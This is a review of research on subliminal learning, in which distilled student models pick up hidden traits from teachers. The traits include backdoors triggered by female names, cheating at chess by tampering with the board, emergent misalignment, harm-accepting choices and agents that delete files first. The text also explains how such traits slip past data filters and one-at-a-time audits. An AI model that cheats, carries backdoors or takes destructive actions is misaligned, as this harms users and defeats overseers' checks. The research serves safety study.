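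Stronger evidence against hidden references is that the same data usually had no effect on students with a different base. A hidden reference to owls should affect any capable model, so the signal probably depends on something the teacher and student share.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a simplified form that needs only a few lines.

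Both models start with weights θ₀. The teacher's training adds a small task vector τ. Let J be the table of how strongly each weight affects each output on the inputs used for distillation. When the student starts training, its outputs differ from the teacher's by approximately

teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ Jτ.

If the student reduces half the squared difference by gradient descent with learning rate η, its first step is

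δ = η JᵀJτ.

The product of this step with τ shows whether the student moves toward the teacher:

τ·δ = η τᵀJᵀJτ = η ‖Jτ‖².

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The derivation does not depend on the subject of the training data, which is why lists of numbers can work. It does require both models to start from the same weights. If they started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would also reflect that difference, and J would not be the same for both.

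The theorem's guarantee covers the teacher's update as a whole, not each trait within it. Suppose a model has two weights that affect its output equally, so J = (1, 1). Training raised the teacher's first weight by 0.3, which gave it a capability, and lowered the second by 0.1, which gave it a disposition. The teacher's output rises by 0.2, and the student's step is proportional to (0.2, 0.2). The dot product of that vector with the teacher's update is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is positive, as the theorem guarantees. But the student's second weight rises where the teacher's fell, so the student gains some of the capability and moves away from the disposition.

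If the teacher's second weight had instead risen by 0.1, the student's two weights would have risen equally, and its ratio of disposition to capability would have been three times the teacher's. In the linear account of merging, where d lists how strongly each weight affects the disposition, a student's first step changes the disposition by η d·JᵀJτ, which can be positive, negative or zero. Distillation can therefore raise or lower the ratio of disposition to capability, which averaging with a neutral partner leaves fixed.

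### From one small step to real training

The theorem also covers only one training step, and real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the whole process in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

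Over 100 runs, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, with a range of 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit classification. The two agreed at least slightly on 78% of the steps, but their average cosine similarity was just 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the researchers removed this shared component from every step, the students matched the spare outputs about as well as before, but their accuracy fell to 10%, so this small but persistent component was enough to transfer the skill.

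Such a push exists only if the teacher's change affects the outputs the student trains on. If Jτ is zero, the student learns nothing from that change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the same kind of digit network in an idealized case where the teacher takes one training step on one example. To a first approximation, a student step then cannot worsen the student's result on that example. But the improvement may be negligible if there are too few spare outputs, or if the student trains on inputs that affect the shared layers differently from real digits. Random noise works well because it excites every part of those layers.

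Zhang and Chen's experiments bear more directly on whether a student can learn one thing from its teacher without picking up another. They trained networks to classify both digits and clothing, then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while still classifying digits correctly. The student, a copy of the original network, learned to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images and never saw the teacher's answers about clothing. Because the original network did not confuse trousers with sandals, retention is the student's rate of confusion divided by the teacher's.

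| Network | Retention of the trouser–sandal confusion |
|---|---|
| Two small convolutional networks | About 0% |
| Narrow fully connected network | 41% |
| Simulated quantum network | 95% |

The 41% has a standard error of 16 points, and wider fully connected networks retained less. Retention rose with the share of the teacher's relevant weight change that was visible in its digit outputs, which Zhang and Chen estimated at 11% for the narrow network and 73% for the quantum one. Convolutional networks seem to keep the two tasks apart, which is what a developer would want. A language model may not keep a skill and a disposition apart in the same way, since it uses the same layers for nearly everything. Zhang and Chen also found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point for the theorem's approximation to hold.

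Transfer also depends on the training method. When Blank and colleagues trained students from three language-model families, transfer appeared reliably with adapters and Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Changing all the weights produced no transfer beyond the models' existing preferences. Plain gradient descent produced none either, although its students fitted the training data about as well. The theorem describes plain gradient descent, so the effect it guarantees can evidently be too small to measure.

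### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that a favorite animal is a simple trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested four traits that are more complex. Each student had the same base model as its teacher, from the Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.6 family.

The first was a skill that no model could have learned before. The researchers generated a small neural network at random and trained the teacher to predict its outputs, four whole numbers computed from four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to reach an R² of 0.92, meaning that it explained 92% of the variation. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions. The researchers deleted every example that contained digits or words from the task, and removed those tokens from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the remaining probabilities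 reached an R² of 0.38. The best linear formula fitted directly to the task's examples reaches 0.27, so the student had learned some of the function's nonlinear structure.

That was the best of three attempts, each with a different random function. The other two students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the scores of the linear formulas for their functions. A student trained on sampled text instead of probabilities had an R² of 0.00, but it still learned the answer format. It always answered with four whole numbers, which the original model did in 0.1% of cases.

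The model could already count letters, but poorly. The teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on the text of those answers raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. When the researchers confined both models' adapters to the attention layers, the student reached 59.8%.

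For the third trait, the teacher learned a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. It then wrote number sequences. Students trained on its probabilities answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, and for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never trained on. They did so for 0.0% of prompts with male names or no names, so a developer who tested such a student without the trigger would not find the backdoor.

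The backdoor also passed through sampled text, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. That student answered in French for 17.0% of prompts with female names at one point in training and 8.5% at the end.

The last trait was a readiness to cheat. In the chess test, a model plays against a chess program and can win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board position. Adding a steering vector to the teacher's internal activations made it cheat in nearly every game. Students trained on the token probabilities of the teacher's number sequences cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

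The table gives retention for each trait. For the random function, the baseline is always guessing the average output.

| Trait | What the student learned from | Baseline | Teacher | Student | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function (R², best of three) | Token probabilities | 0 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 41% |
| The same function | Sampled text | 0 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Letter counting, adapters on all linear layers | Sampled text | 27.3% | 97.6% | 44.1% | 24% |
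| Letter counting, attention layers only | Sampled text | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% | 48% |
| French after a female name | Token probabilities | 0% | 95.5% | 23.5% | 25% |
| Cheating at chess | Token probabilities | 10.9% | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | About 53% |

These students retained skills and dispositions to a broadly similar degree, so unrelated data does not seem to favor either. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and training settings all differ. In an ordinary transfer, the data would also demonstrate the wanted skill, so the student would presumably learn more of it than these students did from unrelated text.

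Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Some of their choices probably made the transfer stronger than it would be in practice. For the main backdoor result, they kept only the half of the number sequences that were most characteristic of the teacher, whereas a cautious developer would do the opposite. They also confined the adapters to attention layers. With adapters of the same size on all attention and feed-forward layers, the student answered in French at most 1.0% of the time. The three backdoor runs ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and each chess result comes from only 64 games.

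The skills were also more than a change of persona. No system prompt the researchers tried reproduced either skill, even with worked examples. A steering vector trained directly on the random function matched the student on ordinary inputs, but when the researchers added 0.5 to each input, its R² fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29.

### Misalignment through on-policy distillation

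In most of this work, the teacher writes the text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared all three methods. Their comparison includes what they believe is the first test of subliminal learning through on-policy distillation. They made each misaligned teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers in one subject (medicine, finance or sports) and one task (advice, tutoring, criticism or summarizing). Each student started from the same aligned model as its teacher.

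The students then trained on 240 harmless prompts from other subjects, with up to five answers to each. When the teacher wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any that looked misaligned or incoherent. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the token probabilities. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned but coherent answers across all twelve combinations of subject and task.

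| Base model | Teacher | Student, sampled text | Student, token probabilities | Student, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation transferred about as much misalignment as training on the teacher's full probabilities, and clearly more than training on the teacher's text. This may be because the student occasionally writes a misaligned answer and the teacher's scores reinforce it. To test this, the researchers screened the student's answers during training and discarded the misaligned ones, keeping 80% to 85% of all answers. The students became just as misaligned. On Llama, the rate was 39.6% with screening and 39.3% without.

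The harmless prompts included requests for advice, and slightly bad advice can pass the filter. Some of the transfer through the teacher's text may therefore be ordinary learning from mediocre advice. This is much less likely with math problems. Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama with 7,500 math problems, then tested the students on medical and sports advice and criticism. On these tests, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The retentions in brackets are based on these rates.

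| Method | Harmless general prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 57.6% (66%) | 25.6% (25%) |
| Token probabilities | 71.5% (85%) | 31.8% (33%) |
| On-policy | 67.2% (79%) | 24.5% (23%) |

Math answers transferred far less misalignment, even though there were more than six times as many of them. But a student with a quarter of its teacher's misalignment still gives harmful answers about a quarter of the time. This experiment is the closest to the opening example, in which a math ability is taken from a donor with an unwanted disposition. The teachers here had no special math ability to pass on, so the experiment measures only how much of the disposition transfers, but a developer also needs to know how much of the ability transfers.

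A misaligned teacher's probabilities can still misalign a student when the text comes from another source. In a smaller test with 2,000 math problems, students trained on the teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers 28.0% of the time when the teacher had written the solutions, and 21.8% when the solutions came from the dataset itself. The teacher also affected which topics the student gave misaligned answers on. One Qwen student was trained on the probabilities of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, using text written by a model misaligned on sports summaries. It gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 5.0%.

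Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which behavior the student acquires and the text determines how much of it. They found the same pattern with an aligned teacher. They started with misaligned Llama students that gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time on medical and financial tests, then distilled the original aligned model into them. The rate fell to 0.4% with harmless text and to 3.3% with the harmful answers that had misaligned the students. Distillation restored alignment almost completely, although it had transferred misalignment only in part. The researchers suggest that the extensive safety training these models received before the experiment may explain the difference. If so, a disposition without such prior training might be harder to restore.

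## Distillation between models with different bases

The theorem that explains subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, so an obvious precaution is to use a student with a different base. Developers often do this anyway, because the strongest teacher available rarely shares a base with the model they want to improve. If skills transferred between different bases but dispositions did not, distillation would separate the two much as recombination separates genes. Early experiments suggested that it might, but later ones found that dispositions can also transfer between different bases. The transfer was usually weak with number lists but substantial in an experiment that used ordinary reasoning.

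### Early failures to transfer

Cloud and colleagues trained student models on number lists from teacher models with various bases. When the teacher was based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a student with the same base picked up the teacher's favorite animal, but a student based on Qwen2.5 did not. Transfer between different GPT models also mostly failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI probably trained from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). Two commercial models with different names may therefore share a base, and an outside developer usually can't check.

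Blank and colleagues tested three animals in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, with 5,000 answers for each combination. The table shows how often each student named the teacher's animal.

| Teacher's animal | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained on OLMo's numbers | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, trained on Qwen's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
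| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

They also trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on numbers generated by a 7B teacher with a preference for cats. The 7B student named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0%. The rates for the other four sizes changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points, so belonging to the same model family was not enough to transfer the preference.

These comparisons use the untrained model as the baseline, which makes small effects hard to see. Tigers became less common in both students' answers, and a drop of five or six points could hide a weak preference passed on by the teacher. The results rule out anything like the 67.7% seen with a shared base, but a gain of a point or two is still possible.

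### Changing one difference at a time

Qwen and OLMo differ in their starting weights, training text, architecture and much else, so a failure between them doesn't show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues used two families of small models, Pythia (mostly 160 million parameters) and OLMo (about a billion), that exist in many near-identical versions. This let them vary the random starting weights, the pretraining text and its order, model size and architecture. The released Pythia versions that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained two replacements.

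They trained students with many combinations of settings, and between different models most combinations did little, so an average could miss any transfer. For their main test, they instead counted the students of biased teachers that beat every control ("exceedances") in each comparison. To find out how many to expect by chance, they shuffled the labels "biased teacher" and "control" 20,000 times and recounted. In all ten comparisons, no shuffle produced as many exceedances as the real labels did.

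| What the teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs, points | 95th percentile, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia:** same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| **OLMo:** same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| Starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
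| Training text only | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| **Pythia models of different sizes** | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| **Pythia and OLMo** | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

None of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that distillation moves a student toward its teacher when they share a starting point, but doesn't rule out transfer when they don't. The theorem also doesn't cover two models pretrained from the same random weights, because their weights already differ when distillation starts.

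The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls, which was 86% of runs between Pythia and OLMo. But the largest effects were far above the median. One Pythia student gained 61.1 points from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order. A developer who runs a single distillation can't assume it will behave like the median run.

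The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Many developers would stop before that point, but the researchers also detected transfer in much shorter runs. The OLMo students lost almost no language ability, so their gains of two to three points are probably a better guide to ordinary practice.

A larger experiment also found weak transfer through numbers between different bases. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama students named cats in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one training seed, but runs on 200,000 lists with two seeds showed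 the same gap.

The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues, whose usual training set has 10,000 lists. Feng and colleagues found that some training methods needed far more lists, even between models with the same base. When they changed all of the student's weights, a preference for cats barely transferred from 25,800 lists but transferred strongly from 500,000.

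### Transfer through probabilities

Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when they used on-policy distillation. The pairs included Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a pairing of Pythia with another OLMo model, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on more of its preference for bears than a teacher made from the student's own base did. In five of those 13, it did so despite having a weaker preference than the same-base teacher.

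Some of this transfer may not be subliminal in the usual sense. The text contained no animal names, but the teacher's probabilities still included them, so the student could learn directly that "bear" was a likely next word. In one version, the student learned only from the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. When the researchers excluded animal names, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model. A developer distilling into a different base might therefore reduce transfer considerably by withholding the probabilities of words related to a known preference. It is much less clear which words to withhold for a disposition such as dishonesty.

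### Good teachers can be poor students

Swapping the teacher and student can change the result a great deal. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

Tang and colleagues studied this by distilling between checkpoints from different stages of the same model's pretraining. Apart from a correction for how close together two checkpoints were, a simple product described the results well:

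transfer from A to B ≈ (A's strength as a teacher) × (B's receptiveness as a student).

For number lists, this formula accounted for 90% to 97% of the variation in Pythia results that the researchers had held out when fitting it. Suppose model A has a teaching strength of 0.9 and a receptiveness of 0.2, while B has 0.3 and 0.8. These are the predicted transfers:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
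| **Teacher A** | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| **Teacher B** | 0.06 | 0.24 |

A would look like a fairly safe teacher if it were tested on a copy of itself, but B would acquire four times as much from A as the copy would. The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of single models. They suggest that the same separation may explain the asymmetry between different models, but have not shown that the formula holds in that case.

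The two abilities also appear at different points in pretraining. With on-policy distillation, a Pythia model could pass on a preference after about 2,000 steps but could acquire one only after about 4,000. In all 33 sets of checkpoint pairs, teachers at 2,000 steps influenced late students, while late teachers had almost no effect on students at 2,000 steps. The late teachers had the stronger preferences, so it was the early students that limited the transfer.

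### A skill and a disposition in the same answers

Animal preferences in number lists are weak evidence about ordinary distillation, where a developer wants the student to learn something useful from the text. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested that case directly. (This is a different Tang from the one who led the Pythia experiments.) Tang and Yen gave teachers opposite dispositions, collected the teachers' correct answers to ordinary questions, and trained students with different bases on those answers.

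The disposition is how a model weighs its task against harm to people. ManagerBench, a set of test scenarios, puts the model in charge of an operation and has it choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model chooses the safer option. A second score measures how often the model chooses the practical option in control scenarios, where only property is at risk.

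Tang and Yen made a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B, using 22 short stories that each end in a decision. They trained each version to continue the stories in one direction while pushing its internal activations toward the other, to make the disposition robust. Neither version differed significantly from the original in general knowledge, instruction following or refusal of harmful requests.

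All the teachers then answered 16,364 science and technical questions with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept only the questions that every teacher, including a control trained on similar stories unrelated to safety, had answered correctly at least once. The harm-accepting, harm-avoiding and original teachers each supplied one correct answer per question. The students therefore learned from the same questions, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

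The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. All three improved on unseen questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. Scores on most other capability tests stayed about the same. The table shows harm avoidance for the teachers and for the two students whose results differed most between teachers. The last two rows come from on-policy distillation.

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
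|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (the teacher itself) | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's text | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's text | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

Measured against the student of the original teacher, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher retained about 57% of its teacher's shift, and the Granite student retained about 65%. The Qwen student of the harm-avoiding teacher shifted by 13.2 points, more than twice as far as its teacher. These comparisons are rough because models may differ in how easily their answers to the same scenarios shift in either direction.

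A capability test would not have revealed the difference. On unseen MMLU-Pro questions, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher answered 57.9% correctly and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher 56.0%, a gap that was not statistically significant. The more harm-avoidant students were also less willing to take the practical option when only property was at risk, so they had acquired a different balance between caution and getting the job done rather than specifically learning to protect people.

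The disposition also affected how students used tools. In PropensityBench, an agent's permitted tool keeps failing while the pressure to finish grows, and a second tool would do the job by harmful means. When the second tool had an openly harmful name, the Qwen and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than the students of the harm-avoiding teacher under all six kinds of pressure. Overall, the results were less consistent and depended on the tool's name, how often a student used tools at all, and how the researchers scored unfinished tasks.

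In Tang and Yen's experiments, on-policy distillation produced a smaller difference between the students of opposite teachers than training on text did (7.4 points versus 27.7 for Qwen, and 9.1 versus 23.5 for Granite). The two methods used different sets of questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. The smaller differences were still statistically significant, even though those students never trained on text written by the teachers. Askin and colleagues found the reverse for models with a shared base, where on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than the teacher's text did.

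### Weaker transfer from Mistral teachers

Tang and Yen repeated the text experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and the effect was much weaker. The three versions of Ministral-8B still fell in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller. The Qwen students of the two opposite teachers differed in the expected direction, but the student of the original teacher did not consistently fall between them. The Granite students hardly differed.

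Weaker dispositions in the teachers probably don't explain this. The two Mistral teachers were 26.8 points apart in harm avoidance, not much less than the 31.4 points between the Qwen teachers. How closely teacher and student are related explains only part of the pattern. The Mistral teachers had their most orderly effect on a student from the same company, but the Qwen teachers strongly affected Granite, a different company's model. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, but one possibility is that models differ in how well they teach and learn.

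The students also showed no consistent effect on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. This is weak evidence that refusal is hard to transfer, because the teachers hardly differed on these tests either. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%. Testing whether refusal transfers between bases would require teachers that differ more in how often they refuse.

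Merging research still lacks a test in which a donor passes on both a useful skill and an unwanted disposition. Tang and Yen's experiment comes close to such a test for distillation, and with Qwen teachers both transferred. But the researchers instilled the disposition deliberately, and one that arises by accident may leave different traces in a teacher's answers. A shift in how often a model accepts a risk is also much simpler than a goal it pursues across many situations.

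### Agents trained on filtered records

Developers also distill agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The student learns from trajectories, which are records of the steps a teacher took or planned. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "clean", and trained students on the rest. They tested the students on 100 new tasks in which deletion was possible but not required, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

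| Teacher → student | Untrained student deletes first | Three trained students | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B → Llama 8B | 1.2% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% | 34.3 |
| Llama 8B → Llama 3B | 3.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% | 13.0 |
| Llama 3B → Llama 8B | 1.2% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% | 14.8 |
| Llama 8B → Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% | 9.3 |

The Qwen result is difficult to interpret. One of the three students deleted less often than the untrained model, and the experiment had no Qwen control. In Llama, a student whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks also became 15.2 points more likely to delete first. The trained teachers wrote short plans that went straight to an action, and students seem to have picked up this habit whether or not the teacher tended to delete things. This habit could explain the entire 9.3-point gain in Qwen.

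Dang and colleagues separated the two effects by letting agents investigate before acting, over several turns with working tools. Llama 8B students of the deletion-prone teacher destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for students of a matched teacher trained to choose reversible actions. Llama 3B students of the 8B teacher did so in 40.9% of episodes, up from 25.0%, but this comparison had no matched control. The study reports no Qwen results for this test.

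A smaller experiment with shell commands gave a larger cross-family effect. The teacher preferred `chmod` for changing file permissions, and Qwen students chose it first in 45% of tasks, up from 0%. This result comes from a single pass over 20 tasks, and the researchers treat it as a sign that the effect exists rather than a measure of its size.

The filter may also have introduced information about the teachers. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans from each of the three 8B teachers, but nearly all of the plans from the control teachers. The student could learn something about its teacher from which tasks remained, even if every remaining plan looked harmless, and an auditor who reads plans one at a time would miss this.

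### Why numbers and prose may give different answers

A model's disposition can affect the text it writes through meaning. A teacher that favors Catholicism may use words such as "grace" and "reverence" slightly more often, and any model trained on English could learn from that. A disposition can also affect text through accidental links in one model's weights. The internal change that makes a model prefer cats might also make it slightly more likely to write 347 than 348. Another model has different accidental links, so it learns nothing about cats from seeing more 347s. Strictly filtering number lists removes most of the effects of meaning but leaves the accidental ones, whereas prose can contain both.

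Blank and colleagues proposed roughly this explanation and tested part of it with steering vectors. Adding a vector to the model it came from generally made that model better at predicting its own text written with the trait. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting number lists Qwen had written with the same trait, but vectors did help two versions of OLMo from the same family predict each other's numbers. OLMo's vectors did not help it predict Qwen's prose, even though some shared meaning should have helped there. The experiment therefore supports the explanation better for numbers than for prose.

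Better evidence about prose comes from phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions and a filter removes references to that preference. Draganov and colleagues found that such preferences can pass between model families. In their data from a teacher that favored Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 contained a word that hinted at the subject without naming it. A newer judge model rejected about half of a sample of those answers but only 2% of the others. When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and filtered it with that judge, students trained with the smallest adapters named Catholicism about half as often. References that the original filter missed therefore seem to explain a good part of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

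The results for probabilities fit the same explanation, since excluding animal names nearly stopped transfer between two sizes of Pythia but not between copies of one model. Tang and Yen's answers were also prose, and the disposition persisted when another model paraphrased them, which suggests that it didn't depend only on the teacher's exact wording.

Part of the difference between numbers and prose may come from how researchers measure the two. Harm avoidance starts near 50%, where a modest influence changes many answers. The gap between 31.0% and 58.7% is about 1.15 in log-odds. An influence of the same size would raise the rate at which a model names an animal from 1% to only about 3%, close to the typical gains through number lists between different bases. A two-point rise in naming cats therefore isn't necessarily a weaker influence than a 28-point change in harm avoidance. A developer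 who tests for a rare disposition should look at log-odds as well as percentages, because a real influence may look negligible in percentages alone.

### A student that starts from scratch

A different base provides some protection. Number lists that strongly affect a student with the teacher's base usually have little effect on students with other bases. Between some pairs, such as Mistral and Granite, a disposition hardly transferred even through prose. The clearest case of separation is a student with no pretraining.

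Unlearning trains a model to stop showing an unwanted ability, but it often suppresses the ability without removing it, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a randomly initialized student on the outputs of an unlearned model. The student learned the abilities its teacher still showed but not the suppressed one, which was much harder to bring back with further training than it was in the teacher.

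Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a method that takes less. It adds random noise to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model, then distills the unlearned model into that copy. More noise removes the hidden ability more thoroughly, but the copy then needs more training to repair the damage.

The result concerns an ability that the teacher no longer shows. If a disposition still affects the teacher's answers, as it did in Tang and Yen's experiment, a new student learns to imitate it too. Starting from scratch may also protect the student only briefly. Pythia models became receptive to a teacher's preference within about 4,000 steps of pretraining, and a student trained entirely on a teacher's outputs would probably reach a similar point while still learning from them.

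## What carries a disposition, and how far it can be removed

A student whose base model differs from its teacher's usually acquires less of the teacher's disposition, but it often still acquires some. A developer may therefore want to remove the disposition from the training data, or from the student afterwards. The methods that can work depend on what carries the disposition. Some researchers have proposed that the carrier is a small share of the tokens, the frequencies of particular numbers, or a single direction in the model's activations. Others have argued that the whole effect is an artifact of training with adapters. Each proposal is supported by a good experiment but explains some other results poorly.

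### Rare tokens and number frequencies

Suppose one teacher model favors cats and another favors owls. If both continue the same list of numbers, they usually write the same number at a given position, but occasionally the first writes 347 where the second writes 512. The positions where they differ are called divergence tokens. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found them at roughly 5% to 18% of positions. The second teacher's numbers are used only for comparison and never enter the training data.

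The main test varied which tokens counted toward the student's loss. Students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it. Divergence tokens also influenced the transfer of misaligned tendencies.

Schrodi and colleagues tested three simpler explanations as well:

- If particular numbers carried the preference, shuffling the numbers among the lists should have preserved it, but transfer dropped sharply.
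- If the carriers were numbers with an accidental link to the animal's name, removing those numbers should have stopped the transfer, but it continued.
- If random sampling gradually leaked the teacher's probabilities, transfer should have stopped when the teacher always wrote its likeliest token. It did not.

Tang and colleagues got a different answer on the first of these. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 lists from a biased teacher. They took lists written by the original model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new lists had the teacher's number frequencies, but each number was independent of the prompt and of its neighbors. Across four preferences and three versions of Pythia, students trained on these lists showed 40% to 92% of the transfer that the teacher's real lists produced. In four OLMo models, with a preference for elephants,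 the figure was 5% to 36%.

The two results can be reconciled, because a teacher that writes 347 instead of 512 at many divergence tokens also changes how often each number appears overall. In Pythia, that overall change seems to carry much of the preference, whereas in OLMo and in the larger chat models used for the shuffling tests, the positions of the numbers matter more. The share of the transfer that frequencies reproduce can also vary during one model's training. For a preference for dogs in one Pythia model, frequencies alone reproduced 62% of the transfer at the end of pretraining and roughly all of it at two earlier checkpoints.

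### A steering vector

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how a choice between two numbers makes a student like cats. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activations. They measured two shifts, each averaged over many prompts:

v(teacher) = activations with the instruction to love cats − activations with a neutral instruction

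v(student) = trained student's activations − original model's activations

During training, the student's shift became steadily more aligned with the teacher's. For the control, which was trained on numbers from a teacher without a preference, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

To test whether the shift causes the transfer, Blank and colleagues removed v(teacher) from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers under the usual instruction. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When the researchers dropped the instruction and added the vector instead, the preference did transfer. They also reset a trained student's activations along v(student) to the original model's values. This removed more than half of the preference but left a substantial part unexplained, and they do not claim that the vector accounts for everything.

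Students also learned to imitate random vectors, but these produced no recognizable trait. On this account, distillation copies whatever shift the teacher has, and the student's behavior changes only if that shift corresponds to something the model represents. This would explain why some animal preferences never transferred. Across 16 animals, how well a vector steered the original model correlated at 0.75 with how often trained students named the animal. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. The correlation may arise simply because strongly biased teachers have both effective vectors and biased students.

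Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree more directly. They report that students imitate a steering vector when the teacher was steered, but not when it was given an instruction. This conflicts with Blank and colleagues' result, because most of their teachers were given an instruction.

A single vector also reproduces complex skills only partly. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on letter counting and applied it at one layer, which raised the model's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On counts outside the training range, the vector produced no correct answers and the student got 11.1% right. Removing one suspicious direction may therefore leave part of a complex disposition in place.

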